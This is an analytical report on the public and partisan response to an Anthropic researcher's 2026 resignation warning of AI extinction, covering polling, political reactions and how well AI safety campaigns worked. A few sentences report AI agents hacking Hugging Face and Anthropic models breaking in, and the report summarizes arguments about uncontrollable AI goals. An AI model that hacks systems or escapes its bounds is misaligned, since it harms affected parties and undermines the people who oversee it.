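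### Beyond the AI world

Those who reacted on the first day included the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the commentator Krystal Ball, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026). They have little in common politically, so their followers got no clear cue about which party to associate with the warning. The Turkish report changed the message slightly, from "by the end of the decade" to "within ten years."

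Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty, Lichtenberg reported. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Coxon appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction, according to Understanding AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wished people a "Happy Coxon Day." He had been warning of extinction for years with far less success.

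Not everything that week was a reaction to Coxon. Lambert (2026) notes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Joe Rogan's interview with Kokotajlo came out on the same day, so Rogan had almost certainly arranged it beforehand. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* reported that King Charles warned of an "existential risk" around the same time, but he was talking about people who might use AI destructively.

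Some people asked someone they knew about the news. A technology writer for Tom's Guide got a text from their mother asking why a researcher would say such a thing (*How AI 'Could kill us all'*). This fits later versions of the two-step flow, in which better-informed people interpret the news for others.

### How company heads responded

Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for a slower pace of AI development. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo points out that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

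Sam Altman, Satya Nadella, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's essay in writing, according to Kleine Zeitung. Altman also told Fortune that it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing worries about safety. The headline of Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon's post with delaying a trillion-dollar listing, but according to the article itself, OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway.

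Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's bravery but doubted his forecast, and called it irresponsible to predict the end of the world, according to Hindustan Times. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air conditioning technician about climate change. Delangue had a point about Coxon's expertise, since Coxon trained models and wasn't a safety specialist, but this objection applies much less to Hubinger, whose job is to study whether people can control such systems.

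All of these men have money at stake, and their positions don't reveal their motives. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Amodei could have agreed with Coxon because he shares Coxon's fears, or because disagreeing would have made him look reckless. Either way, he gave up little by saying so to CNN.

### The charge of coordination

Critics on several sides thought someone had staged the event, though they disagreed about who and why. According to Hindustan Times, some AI enthusiasts saw a plot to bring in global rules that would favor the biggest companies. In France, Epelboin (2026), in *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?*, suspected a campaign to protect closed American models from open Chinese ones. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic."

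The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more detailed case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He traced Coxon's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology that has reportedly received money from the movement's funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from one of the movement's main donors, though Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip." Goertzel concludes that Coxon was already worried about AI when he entered the industry and chose his moment to speak with the help of an experienced network.

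Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He asked about ten people to share the thread, and told CNN that he had revised it several times with a friend. He wanted it to go "a bit viral" but didn't expect what happened. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

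Coxon's and Goertzel's accounts are mostly compatible, because both include planning and help from safety groups. They differ on why Coxon took the jobs. Goertzel is right that the worry came first, since Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. But when a friend urged him to move out of pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, he stayed, which is odd for someone who had joined the industry to change it from inside.

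His finances don't suggest a plot either. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of its shares. The Washington Post reported that he joined in May, which fits his own account, though some critics said he had been there for only six weeks. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he owns shares in OpenAI.

Lambert, who thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, calls the launch "opportunistic media coordination" and sees no conspiracy. This seems the most reasonable reading, since giving a newspaper an exclusive and asking friends to share a post are ordinary ways to publicize a resignation. They may explain the attention in the first hour, but they can't explain 90 million views in a day, because campaign groups use the same methods and don't regularly get that many.

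### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or joint statements since 2023 in which AI researchers gave a similar message. The table compares two of them with Coxon's thread and with a warning about jobs by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* covered Shumer's warning.

| Who | When | Main warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
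| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Matt Shumer | February 2026 | AI will soon take over most work done on a screen | 33 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

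Lambert compares public opinion to ground that was too damp to catch fire, despite years of people striking matches, until the events of 2026 dried it out. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, AI had solved a famous problem in mathematics, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its models the week Coxon resigned. But most participants in Engagious' focus groups that August had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. The summer's news may have mattered mainly because it prepared reporters, politicians and AI researchers to see Coxon as worth their attention.

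paddo credits the insiders who confirmed what Coxon said. Earlier resignations had mostly met with silence from colleagues, but this time Anthropic's own head of alignment science agreed and gave a number. This probably helped, because it turned one man's claim about his colleagues into something that reporters could check. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, and it caused much less of a stir. Influence could also have run the other way. Hubinger might not have replied to a post that nobody was reading, so the confirmation may be partly a result of the attention.

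The case for plain wording is stronger than it may seem. Leike's phrase about "shiny products" could describe any careless company, and Sharma's letter covered several dangers besides AI. In his Senate testimony, William Saunders spoke of "responsible decisions about AGI," and many voters wouldn't have recognized the abbreviation. Coxon used everyday words to describe who might die and when. Shumer's warning was also plain, and it got about 33 times as many views as Sharma's in the same month. A large audience for alarming posts about AI therefore existed well before the summer.

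Chance may account for much of the difference, because small advantages multiply when people pass something on. If 1,000 people repost a warning at the start and each repost leads on average to 0.9 more, the total will be 10,000 reposts. If each leads to 0.99 more, the total will be 100,000. A message that is 10 percent more likely to get passed on can therefore spread ten times as far, and a slow news day or one well-timed reply from a celebrity could make that difference.

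Reposts don't fully explain the difference in views either. By September 13, Coxon's first post had 164,000 reposts, about 33 times as many as Sharma's had after 48 hours, but it had about 170 times as many views. X's algorithm and links from news sites may account for much of the remaining difference.

Everyone who wrote about these causes did so after the thread had spread. If it had reached only a million people, the same writers could have explained its limited reach by saying that Coxon was too junior, had spent little time at Anthropic and wasn't a safety researcher.

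### Attention and belief

Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that people were "finally scared enough to believe it." If so, polls that asked the same question before and after September 8 should show more people giving worried answers afterward.

Reuters/Ipsos polls show little sign of this. The share of people who thought AI had a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, which is within the margin of error. In October, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025, a year before they could have heard of Coxon.

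Coxon may still have had an effect that these polls couldn't detect. If each of the two summer polls had about 1,000 respondents, the true change could have been anything from a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise. If a third of Americans heard his warning and it turned 9 percent of them against AI, that would produce the 3-point rise the polls found, but polls of that size couldn't distinguish it from chance. The October question also can't detect growing fear among people who were already worried. A voter who thought in 2025 that AI might get out of control, and now thinks it almost certainly will, would answer yes both times.

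Other pollsters did find growing concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from September 18 to 21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings. Both are evidence against the view that attention rose but belief didn't. But concern may have been growing before September 8. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, and one week is unlikely to explain that three-year rise.

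Two polls taken soon after the resignation found widespread worry, but neither compared opinion before and after it. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between September 13 and 15. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In the early summer, Jain had found that 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. The 10-point gap between that figure and the first two Politico groups combined doesn't establish that fear rose, because "significant risk" and "likely" are different thresholds.

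Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across these five countries and the United States, between 45 and 51 percent wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, as Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported in Ukraine. On average, 12 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Americans may have been more fearful because they had heard more about Coxon, or they may have been more fearful already.

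CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 American adults from September 16 to 18. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Few wanted to stop AI development completely. That is closer to Amodei's position than to Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban, but Americans may have held this view before either man spoke.

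Even if fear had risen sharply, Coxon's post would not have been the only cause. Within a week of it, Anthropic disclosed another break-in, Amodei called for a slower pace and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Nobody can separate these influences, because there is no similar population that missed the news. A pollster who happened to be interviewing people that week could have come closer to separating them by comparing those who answered on the morning of September 8 with those who answered two days later, before Amodei published his essay.

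The critics' reactions suggest one reason why attention might not turn into belief. People who already distrust AI companies may also distrust someone who has just quit one. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, published in Talking Points Memo, reports that mostly left-leaning critics of AI companies rejected the warning at once because they thought it was another attempt by the industry to scare people. Marcus, a prominent AI skeptic, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account "disconcerting (and plausible)."

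The rise in attention is easier to establish, though most of the evidence is about media coverage rather than how many people remembered the warning. The added attention had limited visible effect on what politicians fought over, and eight weeks later the AI issue that helped decide congressional races was data centers.

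## Trends by party: political leaders and the partisan gap

On September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon's announcement, President Trump told his followers that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. If voters take cues from party leaders, as Zaller's model assumes, his posts should have pushed Republicans and Democrats apart. But Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans, although three years earlier Republicans had been the more worried party.

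### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center has the best record of these trends. Each year it asks whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table gives the percentage who said they were more concerned, with independents counted in the party they lean toward.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
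| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans minus Democrats | +14 | +14 | +13 | +9 | −1 | −7 |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2022 and 2023. It then fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, so the national figure hardly changed.

Most of the change came from the two ends of the political spectrum. Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly moved. But only 10 percent of Republicans were more excited than concerned in 2026, about the same as in 2023. Most of those who stopped being mainly concerned now say they are equally concerned and excited.

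Democrats have also become more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected this rose from 58 to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans barely changed, from 70 to 68 percent.

An NBC News poll in early March 2026 found the same split. Republicans were evenly divided on AI, with 33 percent positive and 33 percent negative, while Democrats were 20 percent positive and 56 percent negative, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). However, Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

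### What party leaders did

In January 2025, days into his second term, Trump announced an AI venture with OpenAI and others. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that year that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration also reversed earlier federal oversight of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). In early 2026 Trump dismissed predictions of mass job losses, recalling similar fears about the internet, and in August he called opponents of data centers "backwards and poor," The New Republic reported.

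Pew's June 2025 survey was the first in its series after Trump returned to office, and the first in which Republicans weren't the more concerned party. That timing fits the idea that Republicans followed him and Democrats reacted against him. But 4 points of the 10-point drop in Republican concern had occurred by the 2024 survey, when Joe Biden was president. The large partisan gap in 2021 is also a problem for Zaller's model, because it existed before the parties' leaders had taken clear sides on AI.

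Republicans have also heard warnings from their own side. Steve Bannon headlined a forum in Washington with Bernie Sanders on September 15, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz have criticized AI or warned about it. A Republican who listens to Bannon and one who listens to Trump get opposite cues, so the theory doesn't predict much about Republicans as a whole.

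Trump's most loyal supporters still feared AI after he had promoted it for a year. In a poll from around the start of March 2026, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found that 61 percent of supporters of his MAGA movement and 58 percent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters. At about the same time, YouGov found Democrats more concerned than Republicans that a technology would end the human race (46 and 37 percent). Conservatives may find losing control more alarming than extinction, or they may be less worried about technologies other than AI. Either way, which party looks more afraid can depend on how the question is worded.

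### The "hoax" posts

Trump wrote three posts about AI doom on September 14, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprinted. He compared the warnings to the investigation of his campaign's ties to Russia and to his two impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. He also called the people warning about AI and data centers "the same people" who had warned about climate change, and "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause." The posts don't mention the Democratic Party, but his followers could easily have told which side he meant. A week later he again compared the warnings to those about climate change, according to Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), though he added that "we will be careful" and that the Justice Department could rein things in.

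Pew had already measured the reversal in June, so the posts can't have caused it, but they could have widened the gap. The best evidence comes from polls on whether AI is developing too fast. YouGov asked about this several times before the posts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports later figures from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats: too fast | Republicans: too fast | Gap |
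|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, late July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Labow, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap was 10 points wider in September than in July. The share of Democrats who said "too fast" rose by 8 points, and the share of Republicans fell by 2. But about 11 percent of people in the July poll didn't choose any of the three answers (too fast, too slow or about right), and almost everyone in the September poll did. If the people who didn't choose in July were spread evenly across the parties, then among those who did, about 76 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans said "too fast." By that measure, the Democrats' figure didn't change between July and September, and the Republicans' fell by 9 points.

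So the same two polls could show Democrats reacting against Trump or Republicans following him, depending on how one counts undecided respondents. The early May poll slightly supports the second reading, because nearly everyone in it also chose an answer, and the Democrats' figure was almost the same as in September. But part of the Republican fall probably came before the posts, and the polls also differ in that AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States and recruits its respondents differently. Each poll includes only several hundred people from each party, so chance alone could produce most of a 10-point change in the gap.

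Polls on extinction are even harder to compare. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution on AI. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) gave the party figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* is the source for the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in the table.

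| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIOD, July 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| The Blaze, September 13–15, 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it | 43% | 34% |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction due to AI | 40% | 24% |

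The gap was 9 points in the September poll, taken around the day of the posts, and 16 points in October. The two polls used different wording, and the September poll sorted people by how they voted in 2024, not by party. Someone who voted for Trump and has since turned against him still counts as being on the right in that poll, which could make the gap look smaller. By October, Trump had also signed the White House accord with six AI companies, so his followers had heard him call the danger a hoax and then seen him ask the companies to guard against it.

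Many Republicans may not have noticed Trump's position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his handling of AI policy. Only 10 percent of Democrats were unsure, and 86 percent disapproved. On AI, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first and 18 percent put innovation first.

Two more surveys from the following days seem to conflict on whether views of AI differ by party. CBS News reported that these views "don't closely follow age or partisanship," based on YouGov interviews from September 16 to 18. In its own poll of September 18 to 21, YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Both results can be right if the parties differ more in how much they worry than in whether they worry. A moderately worried Republican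 and a very worried Democrat would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

Even if pollsters had asked identical questions just before and after the posts, they would have struggled to separate Trump's effect on opinion from Amodei's, because Amodei had called for a slower pace only two days before Trump replied.

### Other explanations for the gap

Democrats may have soured on AI because they associate it with President Trump, whom they dislike. Their opinion of him has hardly changed, since it was already about as low as it could be. Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026) put his net approval among Democrats (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) at −90. But they may now connect him more closely with AI.

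In a ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times. For Anthropic, the gap was only 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This is what one would expect if people judge AI companies partly by how they get along with Trump. But Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026, so its gap before the dispute is unknown.

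Approval of Trump explains Republicans' views of AI less well. Strength In Numbers found that his net approval among Republicans fell from +54 in August to +43 in September. If their views of AI depended on how much they liked him, they should have become more worried that month, but the polls on the pace of AI show no sign that they did.

Data centers are another possible cause of the partisan gap, but opposition to them crosses party lines. In an Associated Press poll that Common Dreams covered, about 60 percent of people in each party supported limits on new ones. The parties differ much more on AI's effect on the environment. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about it, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. The Democratic share was about half in 2025. Data centers could have made AI more partisan by turning it into an environmental issue, even though voters in both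 parties dislike having one nearby.

Expected job losses may matter more. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, and the share of Democrats who expect this rose by 17 points in two years. But Republicans work in the same economy and read about the same layoffs, so something else must explain why only Democrats changed their forecast. Democrats who have come to dislike AI for political reasons may also find it easier to believe that it will destroy jobs.

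The parties' membership may also have changed. Suppose a party has 100 voters and 59 of them are concerned about AI. If 10 concerned voters leave and 10 unconcerned voters join, the figure falls to 49 without anyone changing their mind, which matches the actual fall among Republicans since 2023. But it is unlikely that everyone who left was concerned and everyone who joined was not, so changes in membership probably explain only a small part of the fall. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check this by comparing the same people's answers in 2023 and 2026, grouped by the party they supported in 2023.

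### What makes a new issue partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied American state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, when the parties had few settled positions on AI. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices. Sixty-five percent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Majorities in both parties also called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

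Sixty-seven percent of Democratic legislators preferred formal regulation to a lighter approach, compared with 38 percent of Republican legislators. They also disagreed about uses of AI that touched on older disputes, such as policing. Fifty-one percent of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of the Republicans.

The researchers then followed four cases in which a state passed a law on AI. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some Republicans objected that no such problem existed. The sponsor dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept a rule that the public could inspect how it worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which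 the software threatened, had helped by working on the bill and lobbying for it.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. But two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of applicants.

In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. But a 2022 law restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools won Republican votes, including some from legislators who had fought the insurance bill.

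Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a new issue can become partisan because of how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area they attach it to. Politicians and lobbyists can choose among policy areas to avoid a fight, as the Idaho sponsor did when he argued about secrecy instead of race. This gets harder as AI becomes tied to subjects that each party already has a position on.

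The evidence for each of the four is weak, because they varied together. The Colorado insurance bill was about racial discrimination, and insurers testified against it while no academics testified. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, and six academics testified for it. Any of these differences could explain the Republican votes. Only about 2 percent of the legislators answered the survey, and the researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they may have missed the most bitter disputes.

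Still, the results of the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll largely fit this account. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, which the parties have argued about for generations. The gap was only 13 points on whether people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, which neither party has adopted as an issue.

Politicians may also find it easy to divide voters over AI. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). They grouped people by their answers and found four types. At one end, people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and they favored retraining and education. At the other,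 people expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers, and they favored heavy regulation or bans to protect existing jobs.

These beliefs correlated with people's politics, which the researchers see as an opportunity for politicians who want to campaign on AI. But they surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether voters chose a party that matched their beliefs or learned their beliefs from the party. In Pew's 2024 figures, Republicans expected more job losses than Democrats did, and that gap has since reversed, which is a reason to doubt that the beliefs are deeply rooted.

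### The comparison with climate change

Trump's comparison with climate change also worries people who want AI to stay out of party politics. Republicans and Democrats were much closer on climate change in the 1990s than they are now. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, linked growing Republican skepticism to news coverage in which Democratic politicians were prominent. On this account, many Republicans were reacting against the other party's leaders as much as following their own.

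The same thing may have happened with AI, with the parties reversed. Democrats have grown more concerned about AI while Trump has been its most prominent supporter. His endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 put Democrats off it, and if his support for AI is having the same effect, his praise may worry Democrats more than his calling the danger a hoax reassures Republicans.

The comparison is limited because the heads of the largest AI companies are themselves asking for a slower pace, and it is hard to imagine oil executives doing the same in the 1990s. In his first "hoax" post, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took their request as a reason for suspicion, but a Republican who trusts businesspeople more than scientists or Democrats could take it as a reason to worry about AI.

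### Where the parties agree

Labow reported that, despite the gap, large majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, and that similar shares of each party call these goals highly important. The parties differ more on protecting the environment and competing with other countries. In the September poll by Politico and Public First, Trump's 2024 voters slightly favored pausing AI development over continuing it (44 to 40 percent), while Democratic voters favored a pause by 58 to 28 percent.

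That agreement may be shallower than it looks. Almost nobody opposes "human control," just as nearly all of the state legislators said they supported the careful management of AI. The parties also disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A Democrat and a Republican who both want more regulation may therefore disagree once a bill specifies which agency would write the rules and which president would appoint its head.

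## Evaluations of campaigns for AI safety norms

People who campaign about frontier AI want developers to behave differently, for example by letting outsiders audit their models. A video or an open letter can have that effect only through several steps, and a campaign can succeed at one step without reaching the next.

The lowest rung of this ladder is reach, meaning that people saw the message. Belief and salience come next, then action, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or voting for a candidate. Law means a binding rule that has passed. Company conduct means that a developer did something it would not otherwise have done. The table puts each campaign on the highest rung for which there is any evidence. This standard is generous because the evidence mostly shows that something happened after a campaign, not that the campaign caused it.

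| Campaign | Highest rung | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Reach | Tweets about AI risk jumped for a day |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Reach | News media covered it widely |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Action | More than 71,000 people signed |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Belief | One audience gave higher estimates of the risk after a talk |
| Safety groups' videos | Action | Viewers of one video sent more than 2,000 emails to representatives |
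| Briefings of legislators | Action | Legislators in Britain and the US proposed bans |
| Protests | Action | At most a couple of hundred people came to one rally |
| Churches' appeals | Reach | Religious bodies signed a declaration |
| Industry's paid creators | Reach | More than 80 accounts posted links |
| Election spending, both sides | Action | Candidates whom each side backed won |
| Opposition to data centers | Law | Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures |

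### Open letters and a book

The pause letter of March 2023 is the easiest campaign to judge because its signers made one concrete request, that developers stop training for six months. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, made no specific request. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. To test whether it did, researchers could count how many AI scientists spoke publicly about extinction in the year before and the year after.

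In an early survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up with a new sample, 31 percent disagreed, and researchers asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, which 36 percent of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. Twenty-three percent didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said AI wasn't a threat yet. About 9 percent expected people to stay in control, and 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

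The wording of the statement probably caused some of the first objection. It placed AI beside nuclear war, so respondents had to judge the ranking as well as the risk, and many named climate change as a more urgent problem. Someone who ranks AI below climate change may still want audits. Among those who disagreed, 43 percent of younger people said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so answering all of these objections might still not win over the people who made them.

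The October 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and counted more than 50,000 of them soon after the launch. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most signers therefore signed early, which suggests that the statement mainly attracted people who already agreed with it.

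Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organizers' own polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. If 64 percent of American adults agree, that is about 170 million people. Fewer than one in 2,000 of them signed, though most were probably never asked to. The poll measured an attitude that people already had or formed when they read the question, so it isn't evidence that the statement persuaded anyone.

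International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarizes the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares' book that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, because nobody can inspect or fix the goals such a system ends up with. The best evidence of the book's effect on belief is still Soares' talk at Harvard, which had no comparison group. The book may have mattered more through one of its readers, Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026 and announced a bill to ban superintelligence seven months later. But Sanders has campaigned against the power of billionaires for decades and might have taken up the subject anyway.

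### Creators, and what a view costs

Safety groups now train and fund people who make videos. The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for its first program in early 2026, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Established creators have joined the effort too. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a pledge for a global slowdown, which the Center for AI Safety promises to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Its website advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, but that figure counts people more than once if they follow several of the creators, and subscribers don't necessarily support a slowdown.

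*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, by Chen and Abramovitch, estimates how much viewing time funders get per dollar, adjusted for quality. It multiplies a video's views by its length, the share of it that people watch, and three weights. The first is higher for more influential viewers. The second compares a minute of the video with a minute by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The third runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the funder wants to spread. Good channels produce an estimated 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. Advertising a video on YouTube buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10.

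Much of that gap can come from the weights. Chen and Abramovitch estimate that Miles' channel cost about $1 million and produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing. That is 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as advertising. But they gave his audience a weight of 12 because several people said his videos had led them into AI safety careers. This raises the figure to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. A funder who wants to reach ordinary voters has no reason to apply that weight.

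The data are also questionable. One creator replied that correcting his costs and viewing times raised his score from 18 to 389. He added that viewers watch about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts, not the 33 percent Chen and Abramovitch assumed, and that some channels buy advertising to increase their view counts.

One film did far better than advertising even without weights. The careers charity 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000, including staff time, on a video about *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. By the end of 2025, people had watched 1.4 million hours of it, or more than 500 minutes per dollar. The charity's next film cost slightly more and got less than a third of the viewing time, so the first film's success may have been partly luck. A proposal on the funding site Manifund projected a cost of $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, compared with $10 to $30 for advertising,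 but those were the applicants' own estimates and deserve more caution than results.

None of these figures measures persuasion. The team at 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches its films or whether they change what viewers do. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that funders should count actions instead of minutes watched, and cites a video that led to more than 2,000 emails to representatives. An office would notice that many emails from one district, but if the writers were all American and spread evenly across districts, each House member would have received about five, which an office might not notice.

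The industry's side also pays creators. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links shared by more than 80 influencers on X to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for each click or sign-up. It found about two dozen AI campaigns over more than a year. Most promoted articles that favored the industry or attacked "AI doomers," and only three promoted articles urging caution. Hardly any of the posts disclosed a sponsor. One disclosure named Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic is a project of a watchdog group critical of AI companies. Urban Legend declined to comment. The evidence that the influencers were paid is circumstantial, but the shared tracking links would be hard to explain otherwise.

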